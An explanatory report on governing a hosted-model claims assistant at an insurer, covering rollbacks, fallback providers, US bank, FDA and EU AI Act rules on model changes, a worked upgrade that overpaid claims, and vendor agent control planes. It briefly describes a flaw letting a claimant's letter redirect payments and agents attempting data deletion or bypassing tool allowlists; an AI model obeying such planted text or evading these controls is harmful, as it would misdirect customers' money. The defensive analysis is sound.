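The insurer could test whether any of this works by rehearsing it every few months, switching a copy of the system back to the previous release while test claims are in progress and timing how long it takes. The rehearsal should include a half-finished conversation, a payment with a lost confirmation and a draft that someone has edited. The team on duty should follow the written instructions without help from the engineers who wrote them. The insurer also needs to send the old model a few real requests each day, because credentials expire and providers retire models.

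### A second provider as the way back

Once the provider retires the old version, the insurer has to fall back on another model it has already approved. That model should preferably come from a second provider, so that one company's outage or policy change can't disable both.

Switching to a model the insurer has never tested would be an emergency upgrade. The second model needs its own instructions, tool definitions and results on the 400 test claims. It also needs a signed agreement on data use and enough reserved capacity. The insurer can keep it ready with a shadow run on a small share of live requests.

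The replacement doesn't have to match the main model at everything. If it passes 360 of the 400 cases and the main model passes 376, the insurer might let it draft decisions but send every payment to a person for review. If both models fail, staff have to process the claims themselves, so the insurer needs enough people who still know how to do it.

### Rolling back to known security faults

A rollback can undo security fixes as well as mistakes. Release 32 may have fixed a flaw that let a claimant's letter redirect a payment, and attackers may know about that flaw by the time the company restores release 31. This is a good reason not to restore an old release unchanged.

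The insurer can prevent a rollback from undoing most security fixes by managing them separately from releases. Current access rights, credential revocations, payment limits and patches to the payment service should stay in place whichever release is running. Whenever the insurer adds a fix, it should rerun the tests on the previous release with that fix installed, so that it has tested the combination it would need in an emergency.

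The old model may be easier to manipulate, and the insurer can't patch a hosted model. The insurer can restore release 31 with less authority, for example by letting it draft decisions but not pay claims, and by withholding outside letters from it until staff have read them. If that would still expose customers' data, the insurer should switch the assistant off and have staff handle claims until it has a safe release.

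## Bank, medical-device and EU rules on changing a supplier's model

The insurer has so far set its own rules for replacing a model or returning to an old one. In some industries, regulators also influence these decisions. US banking agencies, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union have all published rules or guidance on model changes, and they differ in how much control they expect a company to have over the model.

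### Validation and change control under SR 11-7

In April 2011, US bank supervisors published guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that estimate credit risk or price derivatives. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 11-7, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it under its own number.

The OCC guidance (2011) describes validation as checking that a model performs as expected for its business use. People with no stake in the result should generally do this work. They examine the model's design, data and assumptions, monitor whether it still works as intended, and compare its outputs with what happened. For example, if a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 default instead of about 200, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once.

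The guidance called for banks to validate each model before first use and after any material change, and to review it at least once a year. Only approved people should be able to alter the model's code, and the bank should log every change. Banks should also track how often staff override the model, much as the insurer counts overturned drafts. But staff are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them, so a low override rate doesn't prove that a model works.

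A bank could apply most of this to a hosted model, but not the rule on altering code, because the provider controls the serving software.

### The 2026 replacement excludes generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to choose controls for these systems.

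The new guidance therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a hosted model that reads the score and drafts the refusal letter. It also drops the minimum of one review a year and is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. A bank that urgently needs a model it hasn't finished validating can use it with extra limits or closer monitoring. This would help a bank whose supplier is about to retire the old version.

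SR 26-2 is not enforceable, even for the models it covers, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

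The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for bank examiners. The framework covers ordinary business uses such as payments and customer service, because the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. It ties controls to the harm a system could do rather than how advanced the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal text (OCC, 2026).

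Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what examiners may look for. Before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document what the system is for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also adapt its checks to a model that the supplier updates continuously. The law firm says the framework creates no new requirements or supervisory expectations for banks.

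State regulators have offered more practical detail. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### What a bank can show about a model it cannot inspect

SR 26-2 says the principles of model risk management still apply when a supplier withholds its code, data or methods. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate the model, and keep checking its results. These principles don't formally cover a hosted language model, but they are a reasonable guide to what an examiner might ask about one.

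A bank that uses a hosted model can show little about the model's design or training data, and nothing about its reward signals beyond what the provider publishes. The bank can still show how the model performs on its own cases, how often staff override it, which versions the bank has tested and what the payment system prevents the model from doing.

The 2011 guidance also told banks to plan for a supplier withdrawing a model. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* suggests that a spreadsheet may be enough to replace a simple model, while replacing a complex one may require a "challenger model". The bank uses this second model for comparison and can fall back on it. For a hosted model, an approved model from another provider could serve as both the comparison and the fallback.

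A bank can't pass its legal duties to its supplier. For example, US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whichever model helped make the decision. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the banking agencies want to replace their 2023 guidance on suppliers with a less detailed text. Under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. Comments were due by 16 November 2026.

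American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the lighter approach in the April guidance, but the article warns that supervisors removed a framework without replacing it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) points out that SR 11-7 assumed static models, while AI companies update theirs continuously. Stanley argues that banks still have to deal with the risks themselves.

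Others want stricter supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners already have tools they can use.

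The agencies have a point that detailed rules for generative AI would date quickly, but the parts of SR 11-7 most useful for a hosted model make sense whatever the technology: testing material changes, counting overrides and planning for a supplier's withdrawal. The exclusion matters most for careless banks, because careful ones will do these things anyway.

### The FDA's advance authorisation of changes

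The maker of a medical device generally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised, known as a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for the plan of a device that uses AI. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and kept the same three parts. A company whose software uses a hosted model to flag possible pneumonia in chest X-rays might write a plan like this.

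| Part of the plan | What it contains | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance the maker expects from them | Move to a named newer version of the model, for the same task and the same patients |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 500 X-rays of confirmed pneumonia from other hospitals, and accept only if the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate lies above 90% |
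| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will reduce the risks | The new version may miss more cases in children, so the maker checks their results separately |

If the new version finds 465 of the 500 cases, the interval runs from about 90.4% to 94.9% and the version passes this test. If it finds 460 (92%), the lower end of the interval is 89.3% and the version fails. A full protocol would also test how often the software raises a false alarm.

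The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose a different approach, but the exception itself is in the statute. The FDA may attach conditions, such as a duty to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Many makers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a plan, the new device has to be compared with the version that existed before any changes under the plan, which limits gradual drift.

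The FDA's final guidance gave makers little extra freedom. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that it stuck closely to the draft, apart from a broader title that covers all AI instead of only machine learning. She explains that a plan should list a limited number of specific changes and specify when they will happen and whether they will be manual or automatic.

In a 2020 article that the FDA cites, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system around medical AI, including how doctors use it, and not just the product. This criticism applies to the X-ray software too, because a new version could pass every test and still do harm if its wording leads doctors to check fewer images themselves.

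### Changes the device maker did not choose

The FDA's guidance applies to AI that "the manufacturer intends to modify over time". It allows automatic changes, such as those that occur when a device keeps learning from new data, but the manufacturer has to describe them in advance and set the tests they must pass. A hosted model can change in ways the device manufacturer neither planned nor knew about.

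An announced new version is the easiest case, because the maker can keep using the old version, run the tests in its protocol and switch only if the new one passes. Describing the change in advance is harder. The next model may not exist when the maker writes its plan, and "whatever model our supplier releases next" is hardly specific. The FDA is more likely to accept a narrower description, such as a new version in the same model family with the same inputs and minimum performance.

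A plan almost certainly can't cover an unannounced change to the provider's servers. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 took effect before any customer could test for it. A maker whose device was affected could not have followed its protocol, which requires the maker to approve a change before patients are exposed to it. Monitoring might reveal the problem, but the change would still be unauthorised.

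When a supplier retires a model, the device maker must switch before the retirement date. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice. If the replacement fails the maker's tests, the maker needs another authorised model or a new FDA submission. The FDA aims to decide the most common type of submission within 90 days of its own review time, so the old model could be retired before the maker has permission to use another.

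The maker therefore needs more control over the model than most hosted services offer. It could negotiate dedicated capacity with a fixed configuration and a later retirement date. If the provider refuses, the maker could run an open-weight model itself. This would avoid silent changes and forced retirement, though the model might be less capable.

### The EU AI Act's timetable and its high-risk list

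The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but most of those duties do not apply yet. The first were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect six days earlier, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

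The list includes systems that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. For insurance, it covers only systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The insurer's claims assistant handles burst pipes, so it is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if the insurer used it to set health insurance premiums.

Companies and advocates disagreed about the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the Act because they considered the rules unclear and overlapping. That November, 127 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Omnibus, which they saw as a rollback of digital rights. The companies had a practical argument, since the technical standards meant to explain the duties were late. But the delay means that if an AI system wrongly scores someone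 as a bad credit risk in early 2027, that person can't rely on the Act's logging rules to find out what happened.

### Logs and the duties of the organisation using the system

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life. Its logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't list specific log fields for most systems, so it doesn't expressly require the model version, which the insurer already logs.

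The Act calls an organisation that uses a system in its work a "deployer". A deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell people when a system on the high-risk list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

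Deployers and the company that supplied the system must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially data protection law, can set a different one. Banks and insurers keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

The six-month minimum can be too short. If a health insurer sets someone's premium on 10 January 2028 and deletes the log on 10 July, it can't use the log to answer a complaint in September. If a high-risk system relied on Claude Code's session logs, the 20-day default retention period that Ben Vanik reported would fall well short of the minimum.

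The words "under their control" leave a large gap for hosted models, because the deployer doesn't have to keep records it never receives. The insurer can keep its prompts, tool calls and results, but not the provider's records of which server answered a request or how the sampling software was configured.

### When a customer becomes the legal provider

The Act uses "provider" more broadly than the AI industry does. A company is the provider of an AI system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, even if another company supplies the model inside. An insurer that built its own premium-setting assistant on a hosted Claude model would be the legal provider of that assistant, while Anthropic would be the provider of the model.

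The provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the insurer instead buys a finished system, it starts as a deployer but can become the provider in three ways.

| What the customer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | The insurer sells a bought-in pricing system to smaller insurers under its own brand |
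| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The insurer replaces the model in a pricing system in a way that its supplier never assessed |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The insurer's personnel department uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants |

A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the provider planned for new model versions and described how it would test them, an upgrade within that plan may not count. If the insurer switches to a different company's model on its own initiative and this affects the system's accuracy, the insurer probably becomes the provider.

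A silent change to a hosted model is harder to classify. The Act makes a customer the provider if it makes the modification itself, and the insurer hasn't modified anything when Anthropic updates its servers. But an insurer that built its own high-risk system is already the system's legal provider, so it remains responsible for compliance and has to assess the system again if the change is substantial.

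Like the FDA, the Act allows some changes to be authorised in advance. For a high-risk system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider set out in its initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This involves much less outside scrutiny than the FDA's approach, because the FDA reviews a maker's plan before it takes effect, while the providers of most systems on the EU's high-risk list assess their own systems.

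A model change can also bring an older system under the Act. High-risk systems that are already in use when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which the Act's preamble treats as equivalent to a substantial modification. An insurer that starts using a system in 2027 and replaces its model in 2028 might lose that exemption. (Public authorities have to bring their systems into line by a fixed date in any case.)

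A customer that fine-tunes a model could become the provider of the model itself. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Tuning a hosted model on a few thousand examples uses a minute fraction of that.

### Required controls and missing information

The FDA expects the most before a change, and the EU will require the most detailed records of use. The US bank guidance leaves nearly every decision about generative AI to the bank.

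| | US banks using generative AI | FDA change control plan | EU high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a change | Left to the bank | Advance FDA authorisation of the plan | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification |
| Tests | Left to the bank; examiners may ask about them | Set in the protocol, with pass marks that the FDA has reviewed | Required, but the provider chooses suitable measures and thresholds |
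| Logs | Left to the bank | Records of each change under the FDA's quality rules | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Left to the bank, according to the possible harm | Depends on the device | Required |
| Information needed from the AI company | Enough to understand the model's design, data and performance, if the bank follows SR 26-2's principles | Enough to describe and test every planned change | Documentation of the model, and a written agreement on information and technical access |

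The EU does the most to help the customer get that information. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to supply documentation to businesses that build on those models. It covers the model's capabilities and limitations, its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. For high-risk systems, the system's provider and the model's supplier will also have to agree in writing on the information and access the system needs.

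The documentation rules don't require the AI company to disclose its reward signals or announce every change to its servers. If a customer becomes the legal provider, the original provider must normally cooperate, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A company that repurposes a chatbot against its supplier's terms could therefore take on all the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

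Before signing a contract, an insurer planning a high-risk use should secure a fixed model version, enough notice of retirement to complete a new assessment, prompt notice of faults and changes to the serving software, and access to the provider's records after an incident. If the provider won't agree, the insurer may have to choose another model or keep the hosted one away from high-risk decisions.

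## How the controls fit together: one model change from notice to rollback

The insurer has to make its controls work together when a model changes, whatever its regulator requires. The example below is invented, except for the dates when Anthropic announced and completed Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement. The assistant starts on release 29, which uses Sonnet 4.5, and moves to Sonnet 5.5 in release 30.

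| Date in 2026 | Step | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Start the replacement | The manager who owns the assistant | Anthropic's notice and a list of the software that calls Sonnet 4.5 |
| 9 October | Fix the manifest for release 30 | The lead engineer | A comparison with release 29: new model, no temperature setting, everything else the same |
| 16 October | Refuse release 30 | The head of claims, as named approver | 14 regressions on the 400 test claims, including three wrongly refused burst pipes |
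| 23 October | Accept the test results | The head of claims | A full rerun with one clarified instruction and no serious regressions |
| 26 October | Accept the contract check | The claims quality manager | Breaches of rules R1 to R6 in the test runs, and the judge's error rate on the new model's replies |
| 28 October | Accept the retrieval and permission tests | The head of security | Searches for files the test user may not read, and attempts to pay 501 euros, pay on another claim and reuse an expired credential, all of which failed |
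| 2 November | Start the canary release | The head of claims | All the results above |
| 4 November | Roll back | The manager on duty | One payment that was 100 euros too high |
| 5 November | Correct the payments | The head of claims | The log of release 30's payments and the policy records |
| 10 November | Add test cases | The claims quality manager | The claim files and answers that two handlers agreed on |

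### The fault on day three

The canary release handled 2% of requests, or about 12 payments a day. Staff approved each payment, and a senior handler rechecked four a day against the full claim file. On Wednesday she found one that was too high.

The fault concerned the excess, the part of a loss that the customer pays. The insurer had raised it from 150 to 250 euros for home policies renewed since 1 July. The old and new policy wordings were both in the document index because each still applied to some customers, and searches often returned both. Sonnet 4.5 had used the right one, but Sonnet 5.5 sometimes used the old one for renewed policies. On a plumber's invoice for 470 euros, it therefore requested a payment of 320 euros instead of 220.

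This payment had passed every check. It was below the 500-euro limit and went to the verified account. The cited clause did cover burst pipes, and the handler was entitled to read both wordings. The approver's screen showed the amount, the account holder and earlier payments, but not the excess.

The test suite had missed the fault because its 400 original claims dated from before July, and staff had since added only cases in which handlers overturned a draft. Sonnet 4.5 applied the new excess correctly, so nobody had overturned a draft over it. A suite that grows only from mistakes won't cover new rules that the old model always applied correctly. A shadow run would probably have shown payment requests of 220 and 320 euros for the same claim, but the insurer had skipped it to save time and the cost of running two models.

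The insurer had decided in advance that a single overpayment would end the canary release. The manager on duty withdrew release 30's permission to pay and sent its requests to release 29, which was still handling the other 98%. This took a few minutes. Handlers restarted release 30's unfinished claims from the claim files.

The log listed 36 payments made by release 30, and a comparison with the policy records showed that four were 100 euros too high. Two were still in the bank's queue, so the finance team cancelled them and paid the correct amounts. The other two had arrived, so the head of claims approved letters asking for the 100 euros back, and both claimants repaid it. All four claimants received a corrected confirmation letter.

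The quality manager added one of the four claims to the suite, along with a claim under the old 150-euro excess. Without the second case, engineers could pass the first by telling the model always to deduct 250 euros. The engineers also changed the search to return only the wording that applies to the customer, and made the payment service look up the excess itself. These changes became release 31, which went through the whole gate again, this time with a shadow run. Release 31 took over all requests on 23 November, a week before Anthropic switched off Sonnet 4.5. Since the switch-off, the insurer's rollback model has been the one it approved from a second provider.

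### What each control needs from the others

The senior handler was fairly lucky to find the fault so soon. One payment in nine was wrong, so four random checks a day had about a 38% chance of catching an error on the first day (1 − (8/9)⁴) and a 76% chance within three days. Until someone noticed, only the permissions limited the loss. The canary release had its own payment limit of 5,000 euros a day, so it could have paid out at most 15,000 euros in three days, but the actual overpayment was 400 euros.

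The correction depended on the log recording the release number. Release 30 made 36 of the about 1,800 payments in those three days. At five minutes each, checking those 36 took three hours, while checking all 1,800 would have taken about 150 hours.

The contract also depends on the log. If a payment is missing from the records, rule R1 lets the assistant pay too much on that claim, and R5 doesn't detect that the confirmation letter is missing.

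Three controls depend on the manifest, which defines what the insurer tested, what "release 30" means in the log and what a rollback restores. If an engineer improves one instruction in the live system without creating a new release, the manifest becomes unreliable for all three. The insurer should therefore block such edits, even though most would be harmless.

No single control covers prevention, detection and repair for every failure.

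| Failure | Prevention | Detection | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires a version | None by the customer | Retirement notices and an inventory of uses | An approved replacement |
| A new version makes new mistakes | Pinned version and approval gate | Side-by-side tests, shadow run, canary release | Rollback, while the provider still serves the old version |
| The provider's servers change under the same model name | None by the customer | Repeated probes and the rate of overturned drafts | A second provider until the first one fixes the fault |
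| A fallback model answers | A list of approved fallbacks | The model name in the response | Staff recheck the affected drafts |
| A draft breaks a written rule | Contract check before anyone sees it | The same check, and the log | A rewrite or a handler's decision |
| A confidential document reaches the wrong reader | Access check during the search | Planted test documents and the retrieval log | None for what the person has read; staff can correct the access rights |
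| The agent tries to delete data | A credential without that right | Alerts on refused calls | Delayed deletion and separate backups |
| A payment is wrong but within the limits | Checks against the insurer's own records | Full review of a sample | A request for repayment |
| The log omits an action | Code that refuses to act unless it can write the record | Comparison with the bank's records | Reconstruction from those records |

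### What GitHub's control plane enforces

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, both sell products they call control planes for agents. GitHub's governs coding agents, so at the insurer it would cover the agents that help engineers write the harness, but not the claims assistant.

GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* explains that administrators can choose which parts of a company may use Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. Claude and Codex have separate settings, so turning off Copilot cloud agent doesn't turn them off. Administrators can select teams by a label such as compliance tier, but GitHub checks the label only when they set the policy. If the insurer later moved a team to a stricter tier, the agent would stay on for that team.

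Companies can also restrict which models their developers use and require a person to review changes to particular files. The insurer could require this review for the release manifest, which would stop an engineer or a coding agent from changing an instruction unnoticed. GitHub recommends human review for files that configure agents, and warns that the cloud agent's built-in protections are "not sufficient on their own".

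The audit log shows which actions agents took and which user each agent was acting for, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available*. It doesn't include the commands an agent ran or the test results it received. Those are in session transcripts, which customers can read on GitHub's website but can't export. An insurer that wants to compare coding sessions over several months, as Ben Vanik did with his Claude Code logs, would need another source.

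GitHub has two ways to restrict the MCP servers that give agents their tools. One checks only the server's name against a company's registry, and GitHub acknowledges that people can bypass it by editing a configuration file. The stricter method uses settings that the company manages centrally. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) says this method blocks a server if the configuration is malformed and requires a server to pass every layer of policy. It covers the Copilot app, the command-line tool and the VS Code editor, but tools for the cloud agent need separate configuration.

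### What Agent 365 enforces

Microsoft's Agent 365 covers many more kinds of agent. Microsoft put it on general sale on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026) and reported in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents (Microsoft, 2026). Administrators get a list of agents and their owners, and can approve, install or block agents. Microsoft is also giving agents built on other companies' platforms, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, their own identities in its directory, so that security staff can revoke an agent's access without affecting its user. That feature was still in preview in November.

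According to Microsoft, blocking an agent built in Foundry affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. If the insurer had built its claims assistant in Foundry and connected it to its own claims software, blocking the assistant would not stop the payments. The insurer would still have to withdraw the assistant's credentials to stop them.

Agent 365 relies on other Microsoft products for much of its enforcement. Defender, the company's security software, can check an agent's tool calls before they run. But according to Trent's configuration guide, the default rule only records suspicious calls, and the customer has to write custom rules to block them. Coverage also varies by agent. Microsoft lists the workflow agent, a type of Foundry agent, as appearing in the registry but sending it no activity data.

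The customer still needs people to run these controls. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* (2026) assigns one administrator to the environments where employees build agents, another to identities and access, and a compliance team to sensitive data. None of these jobs includes deciding whether a claim payment is correct. Agent 365 could show that release 30 had called the payment tool, but the insurer would need its own policy records to discover that the payment should have been 220 euros instead of 320.

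### Nadella's argument for owning the learning loop

Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella argued in two posts in the summer of 2026 that companies should own what they learn from using AI. In June he wrote that a company should be able to replace a "generalist" model without losing the "company veteran" expertise built up around it, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem* (2026) reports. For the insurer, that expertise includes the 402 test claims, the behaviour contract, the logs and the handlers' corrections.

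His July essay, *The Reverse Information Paradox*, adds a warning about providers. It builds on the economist Kenneth Arrow's observation that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer already has it. Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer reveals information to the seller. PPC Land's *Nadella says using AI models forces firms to leak their own know-how* quotes him as saying that customers "pay for intelligence twice", with money and with the knowledge they must supply to get useful answers. The corrections people make when a model is wrong are especially valuable. He therefore wants each company to keep its prompts, evaluations and agent traces inside a boundary it controls, and to be free to change models.

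Friedman argues in *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses* that Nadella fails to distinguish between processing a prompt, storing it, learning from general usage and training a model on it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms prohibit training on customers' content without permission, except for feedback that users submit. If a handler marks an answer as bad in Claude's own app, Anthropic may use the attached conversation for research or training, unless an administrator has disabled the feedback feature. The insurer can avoid this by collecting corrections in its own harness.

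Friedman considers dependence the greater danger and largely agrees with Nadella on that point. A company may own its documents and still be unable to use them without one provider's model. Owning the model's answers doesn't fully solve this, because the major providers restrict training competing models on their outputs. The insurer can use an overturned draft as a test case, but it should check its agreement before training another model on thousands of Claude's drafts.

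Other critics point out that Microsoft stands to gain from the advice. Nolan (2026) notes in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that Microsoft sells the kind of private environment and model-switching layer that Nadella recommends. Microsoft's commercial chief, Judson Althoff, links the advice to a product himself in *Achieving success with AI*, where he repeats Nadella's June warning and then promotes Agent 365 as "the control plane".

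Sofi explains that Microsoft would profit from the advice because when customers can easily swap models, model providers have to compete on price, and more of the money goes to the cloud services the models run on. Microsoft did something similar with MS-DOS, which it licensed to many PC makers. They competed on price while Microsoft kept control of the operating system. A company that builds its tests and data stores with one cloud provider's tools may be able to change models in a week but need a year to change clouds.

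Sofi still thinks the advice is worth taking, and the insurer's example supports that. The 402 test claims are useful whatever Nadella's motive, but his motive is a good reason to keep a copy outside Microsoft's tools. If the claims, the contract and the logs are ordinary files, the insurer can take them to another cloud. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act will also stop cloud providers from charging customers to take their data out. The insurer would still have to rebuild the connections to its search index, identity system and payment service.

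### Relying on the provider, and the cost for small firms

The insurer could reasonably leave more of the work to the provider. The provider sees attacks on all its customers, not just the insurer, and can update a filter for everyone at once. It is also the only one that can retrain the model. Friedman argues that depending on a provider may make economic sense for routine drafting.

The provider's controls are weakest on matters specific to the customer. Anthropic has no reason to know that the excess rose to 250 euros in July. A provider may also weigh risks differently, as OpenAI did when it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. It can also lose permission to offer a model, as Anthropic did for almost three weeks with Fable 5. The insurer should keep the provider's filters on and also run its own checks on payments and customer records.

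A small firm can't copy everything the insurer does. Agent 365 costs 15 dollars a month for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, so an insurance broker with 20 such employees would pay 3,600 dollars a year. Microsoft also offers controls that reduce an agent's access as its risk score rises, but Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) warns small organisations that some of these controls require E7, a more expensive licence.

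Staff time would probably cost more than the licences. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every test claim, 400 claims take 200 hours. The broker might manage 50 claims, which would take 25 hours. But even if that test found no serious errors, it would rule out only serious error rates above about 6%, which is far too weak a result to justify automatic payments.

The broker's simplest safeguard is to give the assistant no payment tool. The broker then also needs a pinned version, a small test suite, a log and someone who reads each draft before it goes out. The assistant would save less time, but a model change could send money to the wrong person only if someone at the broker also made a mistake.

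### When the gateway fails

Every model request depends on the insurer's gateway. If it is down 0.1% of the time, the assistant stops for nearly nine hours a year, even if every model is working. A second gateway helps when a machine breaks, but not when both gateways load the same faulty list of approved models, so the insurer should try each change to the list on one gateway first.

The coding tool Amp has a similar weakness. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* explains that if a machine can't reach the company's registry of approved tools, Amp blocks every MCP server it would otherwise start. That is the safer response to a failed check, but one broken registry can stop all of a company's agents from using those servers.

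A rented control plane, like a hosted model, can change or disappear. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* gave customers 45 days between the launch of a new registration interface and the start of the old one's retirement. Agents registered only through the old interface would stop working unless someone registered them again.

A central system is also an attractive target. To connect Agent 365 to Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asks for a key that can list, run and delete agents there. Someone who stole the key could delete every Bedrock agent it covers. Microsoft has since begun previewing connections without stored keys.

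The insurer can limit the damage by keeping its checks on payments and document access outside the gateway, so they still apply if an attacker takes over the gateway. If the gateway goes down, handlers process claims by hand.
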